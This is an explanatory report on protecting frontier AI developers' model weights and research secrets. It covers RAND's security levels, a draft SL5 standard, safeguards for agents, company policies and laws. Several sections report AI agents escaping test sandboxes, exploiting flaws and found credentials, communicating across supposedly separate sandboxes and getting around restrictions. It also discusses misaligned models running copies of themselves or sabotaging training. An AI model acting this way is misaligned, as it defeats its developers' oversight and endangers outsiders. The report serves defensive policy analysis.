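Defenders can also change the network during an attack. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes tests in which an automated defender closed connections and changed rules while AI agents were attacking. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the set-up. Alias Robotics sells this kind of defence, and the range is so wide that the figures support only the general point that an agent that can beat a static network may fail when the network changes. Automatic changes could also interrupt a frontier developer's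 research or its service to customers.

Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, old systems or real users. At a frontier developer, an agent would have more to explore and more chances to set off an alarm, but it might also find an exposed password, a forgotten server or an employee it could trick. When models from four developers reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means like these.

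To steal a model's weights, an intruder with administrator control of the network would still have to get past separate controls on access to the weights and on outgoing traffic. Some barriers are physical, such as locked rooms and machines with no network connection, and an agent would need a person's help to get past them. Zero Energy tested none of these barriers, since the models only had to gain control, not take anything out. An intruder that wanted computing power or credentials would face fewer of them.

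The setup error makes Zero Energy a less useful test of outside attacks, but more relevant to the agents a developer uses every day. Those agents already have a foothold in the developer's network. They usually also have login details, which the Astra models lacked.

AISI plans to test the two situations separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and one inside it. It also plans to test models from other developers. Only OpenAI's models have attempted Zero Energy so far, and it is unclear how well Anthropic's or Google's newest models would do.

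## What security do experts recommend for frontier developers?

Experts recommend that developers store their model weights in few places, give few people access to them, and limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND arranged such measures in five levels, and in 2024 judged the highest level impossible at the time. Most of the measures work against an agent outside the company much as they do against a human hacker. Several do little against an agent that already has authorised access, so specialists have proposed further safeguards for agents.

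### Five levels of security

Each of RAND's security levels should withstand the attacker grade with the same number. RAND worked with experts to list the minimum measures a company would probably need for each level. The lists are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also needs everything listed for SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Main additions | Independent layers of security |
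|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Regular software updates, stronger logins, basic staff training | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, an insider-risk programme | Two |
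| SL4 | State hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, protected computation | Four |
| SL5 | The strongest states in their top-priority operations | A completely separate network, protection equal to that of top-secret material | Eight |

The first two levels are mostly good ordinary practice. At SL1, RAND advises companies to buy established security products, because home-made ones are likely to introduce more flaws than they fix. The main task at SL2 is to apply the basics everywhere. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

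From SL3 upwards, a company has to assume that attackers have access or knowledge it did not expect. For example, they may be employees, or they may know of unreported software flaws. The higher levels therefore call for several independent layers of security, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. At SL4, the company also uses specialised hardware to protect the most critical points, rather than relying on software or general-purpose hardware.

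RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the relevant attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A company may have excellent software security and still have its weights stolen from a second copy on a poorly protected machine. RAND therefore recommends that companies finish most of one security level before spending heavily on the next, except for measures that take years to build.

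### How the measures protect the weights

Each additional copy of the weights must also be protected. At SL2, a company stores its copies on a limited number of monitored servers and not on laptops. At SL5, it keeps all copies on a completely isolated network, except those used to serve customers.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted software can ease this conflict. Most researchers need to run a model or test changes to it, which they can do through a program that never gives them the whole weight file.

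The experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A tight enough limit makes a theft take months instead of hours. Some experts thought such a limit extremely useful, with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

Experts agreed much more about confidential computing. Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data in a sealed part of the hardware that the rest of the computer can't read. The hardware can also prove which code it is running before anyone sends it the weights. In mid-2024 RAND considered the technology promising but not ready for everyday use. Gekker and colleagues reported that by 2026 major chip makers and cloud companies were selling suitable hardware, and AI developers were working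 with cloud companies to use it. They still found a large gap between demonstrations and working systems.

Other measures deal with people and suppliers. An SL3 company watches for signs that an employee may be stealing data, and an SL4 company occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets its investors. SL3 also requires checks on the whole supply chain, from software to air conditioners. At SL5, the company makes critical hardware and software itself or buys it only from extremely reliable suppliers.

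Companies should also pay skilled attackers to test these defenses, known as red-teaming. SL2 requires outside reviews. SL3 requires an elite team that can study the company's code and pose as an insider. At SL4, testers also try to copy the weights out.

A company could easily meet such a requirement technically by hiring a small team and forbidding it to attempt serious attacks. Gekker and colleagues therefore want specifications that state how much skilled labour and money a test needs, which tactics the testers may use, and how soon the company must fix what they find. Their example allows two weeks for urgent flaws and four for other serious ones, followed by a second test to check the repairs.

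### A standard for the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5, written for the SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. About 100 specialists contribute to the Task Force's technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers, government experts and data-centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though they may not endorse all of it.

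The task force wants developers to be able to move to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding that they need to. It does not expect them to move immediately.

The standard is an addition to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US government's standards agency, NIST. A control is a specific safeguard, such as requiring two people to approve an action. The draft covers 43 controls in 10 families, including access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. For each control, it repeats NIST's wording and adds what SL5 requires. Many companies with strict security already use the catalogue, so they can see what would be new. SL5 also needs many controls that the draft leaves for later versions.

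The draft starts with buildings, hardware and workforce because a company can't add these at short notice. Special facilities take years to build. Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before they manufacture it, so developers must ask for these features long before they buy the chips. A company also needs time to vet staff and set up a programme to monitor them.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a network with no connection to the outside world. Its computers would be kept in windowless, shielded rooms built to a version of the rules for American intelligence facilities. Within the network, separate "weight enclaves" would hold the model weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only code the company had tested and approved.

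Hardware would cap the data leaving an enclave, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The right cap depends on how much output the company needs. If 30,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the cap would have to allow 6 megabytes a second. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model could leave the enclave in under four days.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the traffic by processing answers inside the enclave and sending out only what is needed, leaving out, for example, the model's written reasoning. That would allow a much tighter cap, but any monitor that reads the reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave too.

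The staff rules use five sensitivity levels. People at the highest level would be checked again every 13 months. Two of them would have to be present whenever anyone was in a protected area, and at least one would have to help approve any operation on the weights.

A model that the public uses could not run on a network cut off from the internet. The standard suits a company whose most valuable model does internal research, and Thiergart and colleagues expect more of the value of frontier models to come from such work.

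According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies on their present course will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's work on the five levels, proposes a national effort to get there sooner.

### Protecting research secrets

RAND's 2024 security levels cover only the theft of model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later added five levels for protecting algorithmic insights, drawing on 20 experts who attended a workshop in May 2025 or sent in their views.

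Companies can keep weights off every laptop, but they can't do this with the ideas their researchers use every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, including six that their earlier work on weights did not include. These six include learning secrets from former employees, drawing them out of someone in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The workshop experts worried most about people leaking insights, often by accident.

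Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect, so a company can't assume its most valuable insights are hard to steal.

They mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing research so that people learn only the parts they need for their work. At the second level, this is an informal habit. The third level introduces formal groups with access lists. At the fourth, computer systems enforce the separation, so even an administrator in one group can't read another group's files. At the fifth, nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive groups.

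The upper levels would considerably restrict how employees work and live. At the fourth level, staff could work remotely only from approved places, would need permission for some foreign travel, and would be screened when leaving secure areas. The company might also plant false details in documents to trace leaks. The fifth level would end remote work on protected insights and may require staff to live on site.

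A developer can choose different security levels for weights and insights. For example, it could aim for the fourth level for weights and the second for insights if it thought attackers were more likely to target the weights. But the two choices are not fully independent, since stolen weights can reveal some insights.

Some of the measures deal with leaks through AI tools. At the first level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend private copies of AI models for internal tests, and at the second, controls on using insights as training data. At the fourth, they rule out coding assistants that run on outside computers. The company would also have to limit which groups' files an internal assistant can read.

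### What specialists would do first

Gekker and colleagues' July 2026 agenda gives a broader view of priorities. Fourteen workshop participants scored possible projects for importance, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be. The researchers also ranked the projects by cost-effectiveness, accounting for the effort needed and how much others were already doing.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
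|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage | A shared collection of security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for elite red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission systems for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | A risk-management framework for agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studies of how AI could attack the systems it runs on |

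Many of the most important projects need governments or new technology, while the most cost-effective ones mostly give companies common tools and procedures. Only information sharing and the risk-management framework for agents ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness.

With so few people scoring, small differences in rank mean little. Some of the paper's authors also have a financial interest in the results. They include Irregular's staff and a co-founder of Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring agents. RAND told the paper's independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias.

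The case for incident plans is strong wherever they rank among the recommendations. Gekker and colleagues want companies to decide in advance who may isolate a system, stop a training process or return to an earlier version of a model. In July, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping tests after an alert about their own network. Agreeing beforehand who could stop the tests might have saved some of that time, provided staff recognised the alert as serious.

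### Which measures hold against agents?

RAND wrote its levels mainly with human attackers in mind. The table below applies its measures to agents, using the evidence from 2026.

| Measure | Against an agent outside | Against an agent with authorised access |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt updates and well-protected passwords | Useful | Useful for stopping it from spreading |
| Few copies of the weights | Useful | Useful |
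| A separate network | Very useful | Prevents most escapes, but not misuse inside |
| A cap on outgoing data | Useful for weights, but not for short secrets | The same |
| Vetting and training staff | Useful against deception and bribery | Little direct effect |
| Approval by two people | Useful | Useful, unless similar agents replace the people |
| Monitoring | Useful if somebody responds in time | Useful, but people can review very little |

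An agent outside the company faces the same barriers as a human attacker, so the measures still make sense. But because agents give weaker attackers some of the skills of stronger ones, a company that once chose SL2 may now need at least part of SL3.

Companies need people or automated systems that can respond to attacks within hours, including at night, because a secure setup alone is not enough. OpenAI's Astra models took over the hardened Zero Energy test network, helped by a setup error and the absence of staff.

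The levels are less suited to an agent that works inside the company. SL3 covers insiders, but some of its measures, such as security training, are meant for people and do little about agents.

Technical limits are more reliable because they don't depend on why someone breaks the rules. A program that lets users run a model but never read its weights restricts a researcher and an agent equally, and so does a cap on outgoing data.

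An agent can also do harm without taking anything out of the company's network. RAND's security levels were not designed to stop an agent from running extra copies of itself on the company's own chips or altering the next model's training. Isolating the network would not prevent either, since both happen inside it.

Thiergart and colleagues aim to prevent sabotage as well as theft, and they treat misaligned models as a kind of insider threat. They expect defences against states to help against such models too, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned models. Part of the design is still relevant, because AI models would run research experiments on confined machines outside the weight enclaves and so would not be on machines that held the weights.

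### Safeguards designed for agents

Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own temporary identity, with permission to do only its current task and no access once that task ends. If such an agent misbehaved, it could reach much less than one acting with an employee's permissions, and the logs would show which task it had been doing.

Narrow permissions would make some of what happened in July harder, but they would not be enough by themselves. OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them by exploiting software flaws and using credentials they found. Narrow permissions work only if the systems that enforce them are secure.

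The company must also decide which actions need a person's approval. If agents ask too often, people will start approving requests without reading them. Gekker and colleagues suggest showing reviewers a short summary that highlights the riskiest part of a request, and letting them check the summary against the full record.

They also suggest letting an agent go ahead provisionally and undoing its work if a person later refuses permission. This could suit changes to a document or a test system, but not irreversible actions such as sending weights outside the company.

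Gekker and colleagues advise against relying mainly on agents to check other agents' work, although this could save a company more time. They prefer human review, limits built into hardware, or formal verification, because agents trained on similar data may miss the same problems and be fooled by the same misleading text. Two human reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a property under all the conditions the proof covers. A company might prove, for example, that an agent can't send more than a set amount of data to outside networks, or that only a limited amount of information can pass between agents that share a system. The limit on information passing between agents would have been relevant at OpenAI, where agents in supposedly separate sandboxes communicated through a shared package server.

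Such proofs used to take so much expert labour that few companies attempted them, but AI coding agents may now make them practical. However, a proof covers only the property that someone specified. For example, a proven limit on outgoing data would not stop an agent from sabotaging an experiment.

Companies need to monitor agents continuously. Gekker and colleagues want a framework that sets clear limits on what agents may do alone, requires real-time monitoring, and assigns responsibility for acting when something goes wrong. They also recommend systematically studying how an AI model might attack the systems it runs on, and using the results to decide which actions to watch most closely.

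### Costs and objections

The most immediate objection to strict security is that it slows research. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. At SL5, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule about physical media might prevent developers from training a model across several sites.

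Safety research could suffer as well, because researchers who look for dangerous behaviour need to experiment on the newest models, which a company would guard most closely. Restricted software for using the weights would help with some experiments, but probably less with those that examine a model's inner workings. Thiergart and colleagues would let researchers try out new code quickly elsewhere on the isolated network and require full testing only for code that enters a weight enclave.

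Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that it was both needed and expensive. The experts disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the expense. A developer whose models are about to speed up its own research has much more to protect than one whose methods will be public in a few weeks.

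Some of the recommended measures don't exist yet. In 2024 RAND called for a specialised hardware module that would let a company use its weights without exposing them, and two years later Gekker and colleagues listed a similar device as still needing development. Thiergart and colleagues write that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the computer around them, and that chip makers' security guarantees don't cover physical attacks. They also know of no reliable way to detect training data that a skilled attacker has altered.

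RAND says its list of security measures leaves out any that need new scientific research or might prove impossible. Most of the remaining work is engineering, which a company can start now. Detecting harmful training data is an exception, and Thiergart and colleagues say it needs a breakthrough.

It is unclear whether any company can keep out a determined state. RAND's experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states' top-priority operations. Nobody has publicly tested either view on a real frontier developer.

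Even if the pessimists are right about the strongest states, better security would still stop weaker ones and criminal groups. It would also make attacks more expensive and slower, giving the company more time to notice them. Governments could help defend against the strongest states. RAND thinks SL5 will probably require assistance from national security agencies, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether private companies can vet staff well enough without it. Companies can't run the same checks as a government, and privacy laws such as California's may limit how closely they can monitor employees.

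Government help and strict secrecy may also concentrate power. If only a small group of vetted people knows what the best models can do and how to build them, outsiders have less chance to object to how that group uses the models. Compartmentalisation could also hide wrongdoing from employees who would otherwise report it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should keep secret, and they call the choice between sharing and control highly contested.

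Weak security would not spread power evenly either, because it would mainly benefit whoever was best at stealing. Some security measures also limit powerful people. Requiring two people to approve any use of a model's weights can stop a single executive from misusing the model, as long as the rule applies to executives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at their second level, and Gekker and colleagues want outside auditors to be able to check companies' security. A company can also publish its safety test results while keeping its training methods secret.

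## How well are developers protected now, and who holds them to it?

Frontier developers have strengthened their security in 2026, but outsiders can't tell how strong it now is. In the best-known outside estimate, from May 2025, one specialist judged that most of them were between SL2 and SL3, the levels meant to stop professional hackers and criminal groups. The companies largely decide for themselves how much protection their models need. State laws in California and New York mostly require them to publish their plans and report serious incidents, while a European code is more demanding.

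### What the companies promise

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four such thresholds. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

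| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing protections or improve them | Prevent opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these types | Apply those protections to more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
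| Sabotage important work that people rely on it to do | Report on the model's behaviour and how the company monitors it | Restrict and monitor models inside the company |
| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Keep central records of AI development and search them for threats | Security roughly at SL4, and protection against even the most trusted insiders |

Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

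Anthropic's current policy still promises a delay in one situation: when the company has a model past the top threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company itself decides what counts as a good argument.

Anthropic's existing protections date from May 2025 and are meant to stop most attackers. Shortly before introducing them, the company narrowed the range of attackers they had to stop. Its policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised, according to the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

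The top threshold is high. Anthropic would consider it met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research doubled the pace of AI progress. If developers normally triple both their compute and their training efficiency each year, a ninefold gain, then doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain.

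The thresholds measure how much harm a model could do, which is only a rough guide to how hard someone would try to steal it. A rival or a state might badly want a model that falls well below them.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October, Anthropic says its models could plausibly automate AI research as soon as early 2027. By 1 January, it aims to have comprehensive records of its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. But it aims to strengthen its internal systems more broadly only by 1 July, and to have made just "a strong majority" of the planned improvements by then. Its models might therefore be able to automate AI research before this work is finished. Anthropic describes these goals as public targets rather than firm commitments.

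OpenAI and Google also address models they use internally. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says safeguards must withstand both malicious people, including insiders, and misaligned models. Version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework gives examples of safeguards for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. Delaney and colleagues cite both passages as evidence that leading developers recognise the risk.

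The July agents broke out while running on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical, so its strictest rules did not yet apply. If a company waits for that rating before it improves containment, agents may break out first.

### Where developers stand

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave the best-known outside estimate in a talk in May 2025. She judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have begun some SL4 work, and that others were much further behind (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She said that no company had stated this publicly. Some developers still kept model weights on researchers' laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2.

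The estimate is a year and a half old, and attackers and defenders have both improved since. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was running more agents than its usual access controls and monitoring could handle. Anthropic said in August that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams had paused most new features.

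Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it. Both measures would be familiar to RAND's experts, and Anthropic's weights are probably harder to steal than they were in 2025. But the company has not said which of RAND's security levels it has reached, and it says in its roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

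Real attacks provide some evidence. The criminal group GTG-50020 failed to reach an unreleased Claude model, which suggests Anthropic can stop at least some organised criminals. By contrast, the agents that took over one of OpenAI's research clusters in July started with far less access than most employees have. RAND expects a company at SL3 to withstand insiders, so OpenAI's research network probably fell short of that standard. The company's model weights may have had better protection.

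Neither case shows how well a developer would withstand an attack by a state. METR's study of early 2026 covered rogue deployments, not state attacks. There is even less public evidence for Google and Meta.

### Why outsiders can check so little

Companies have good reason to keep some details of their defences secret, because a full description would help attackers. Anthropic leaves parts of its roadmap out of the public version partly for this reason. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report their protections against insiders to regulators in confidence, since a dishonest employee could use a public report as a guide. Secrecy also makes it easy for a company to hide weak security.

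An auditor could check the defences without publishing the details, but developers mostly choose whether to allow an audit. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model past the top threshold and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review.

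The terms of such a review are fairly strong. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see almost everything, and they can publish criticism. Anthropic also commissions a check about once a year on whether it has followed the policy's procedures, but this doesn't cover whether its security works.

Without regular audits, the public depends on what companies find and report about themselves, and companies can make honest mistakes. In August, Anthropic published a risk report that corrected its previous one, according to The Next Web.

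Developers may also disclose only part of what they know. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had withheld any information from METR and Redwood Research, and how it had missed nearly 20,000 messages that its agents posted on public websites.

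Outside investigators can also become targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But an auditor with access to several developers' unreleased models would be worth attacking, so it would need security close to that of the companies it checks.

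### What changed after July

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026). Both companies then changed how they run tests and training.

OpenAI set out its plan in the technical report of 26 August. Some changes were already in force, and others were still in development.

| Problem in July | OpenAI's change | State of the work in August |
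|---|---|---|
| Agents got online through a shared server | High-risk agents may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a restricted service | Rule in force, with wider limits on research systems under way |
| One weakness could undo the isolation | Separate virtual machines and two independent layers of network controls | Under way |
| Nobody was checking these agents' reasoning automatically | Monitoring of frontier models in training and tests as well as in coding | Expanded, with the aim of covering every model that uses tools |
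| Staff took hours to stop the tests | Staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Rule announced, but tools for stopping whole groups of tests not finished |
| Warnings did not reach the right people | A protocol that says who must be told and who can stop the work | In development |

The 30-minute rule would probably have led to a faster response on 19 July. It might not have helped on 27 June, when staff knew that agents were misusing the package server but let the test continue. To address this kind of mistake, OpenAI had started a list of behaviours that require escalation, such as agents coordinating without permission, but had not finished it.

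OpenAI also plans to train its models on more data about unauthorised access and harm to outsiders, and to extend its checks for misaligned behaviour to models it does not intend to release. It will also set limits for training runs. Depending on how serious the behaviour is, staff would contain the model immediately, fix the problem during training, or fix it before the next run.

This part of the plan may matter more than the stronger sandboxes. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle". Agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motives, they will look for any remaining holes. Containment is still worth having because nobody knows how to reliably remove those motives.

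Outsiders have not publicly assessed whether the plan works. METR's investigation excluded OpenAI's planned remedies, according to the report text reproduced by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI says its own safety governance bodies (a group of its safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board) reviewed the work.

Anthropic's work in April overlooked its tests, especially those that other companies ran. After July it built software that watches high-risk tests as they run. If an agent tries to escape, the software blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to confirm that each task can be solved and to tell the agent plainly what is off limits. Both requests address causes of the summer's incidents, in which impossible tasks and unclear limits had led several agents to misbehave.

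During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments its models trained in, for problems that included broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It put them back only after fixing them. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days.

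So the delay barely slows the field as a whole. But it could still help security, because six weeks is enough time for Anthropic to fix known weaknesses before it has a more valuable model to protect. How much it helps depends on what Anthropic fixes in that time, which outsiders will find hard to see.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues. Both require developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer handles catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

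Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a company could comply by following a weak one. A company that promised more would run a greater legal risk if it fell short.

SB 53, as California passed it in 2025, also requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. According to Delaney and colleagues, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Weight theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would count any unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights as one.

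The definition in SB 53 leaves out many of the forms this threat would take. A state could steal a model and use it secretly for years, and no one could link the model to an injury.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must guard against both human and AI insiders. They must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office, which supervises such models, and explain how they use a model to develop or oversee other models. They have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on how bad it is.

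The code applies only to companies that sign it, though others must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It is unclear whether the act covers a model used only inside the company, such as an unreleased model that does research there, but the code's definition of use includes use by the developer.

In May 2026, no federal framework required companies to submit to an independent assessment of their internal risks, as Secure AI Now pointed out in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

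### The lawsuit and the calls for an independent investigation

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". Its technical report, published before the suit, contains material that either side could use. In it, OpenAI describes the models' actions as unintended and says the isolated test environment reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. But OpenAI also reports that agents had been getting around restrictions since May, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

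A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it would not give an investigator voluntarily. But it comes after the harm, and it is mainly meant to decide who is liable. The same is partly true of congressional investigations, such as the one Senator Josh Hawley opened into the attack (Washington Examiner, *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*).

METR proposed a more technical investigation on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. It wants developers to log incidents in which agents defy human intentions, and to let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents across the four companies in its risk report.

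The researchers would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether a training run had rewarded similar behaviour. Finally, they would judge whether the developer's planned remedies address that cause.

This would take weeks or months. Researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the data and retrain a model to see whether its behaviour changed.

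METR's own six-day investigation of the July attack fell well short of this. Its researchers could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI had an obvious safety reason for doing so, but it meant nobody outside the company could test why the model had behaved as it did.

Investigators also depend on the information a company has kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers retain records of what agents did, documentation of the system, and information about the tools the agents used, so they can supply them on request. Requiring developers to keep this material would cost little compared with most security measures, and would be useful even if the law required nothing else.

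### Should the rules be binding?

The best argument for voluntary rules is that AI changes faster than laws do. Anthropic has revised its policy four times since rewriting it in February 2026, and says it can't yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. A 2024 law requiring particular safeguards might have dealt mostly with human employees rather than tens of thousands of agents. Companies have also taken some expensive measures that no law required, such as Anthropic's security work in April.

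Governments can encourage better security without requiring it. Thiergart suggests giving developers cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations if they reach a certain security level. This would make security less of a competitive disadvantage, though someone would have to check that a company had reached that level.

In September, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, the lawmakers behind SB 53 and the RAISE Act, joined a colleague from Illinois in asking leading companies for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Companies could agree on a pact sooner than most legislatures could pass a law, but any company could leave once keeping its promises became burdensome.

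Competition is the main reason to doubt that voluntary rules will be enough. A developer that spends heavily on security pays the whole bill, even though much of the harm would fall on the public if a dangerous model escaped or a criminal stole it. Anthropic gives competition as its reason for not promising SL4 unilaterally. It says the best way to put its industry recommendations into practice is probably for outside bodies to judge every developer's case for safety. Cotra also wants common rules, enforced "uniformly and fairly".

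Six members of the U.S. House from both parties introduced a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful AI models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to a news report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reproduces. A separate Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt a model. California's legislature advanced a bill on independent verification, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

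Binding rules on audits, record-keeping and incident reports seem easier to justify than a fixed list of security controls, because they would stay useful as agents improve and would give regulators evidence for deciding whether stricter rules are necessary. They would not settle how much protection is enough. An auditor can confirm that a company is at SL3, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough protection to run a model that could speed up a rival state's AI research.
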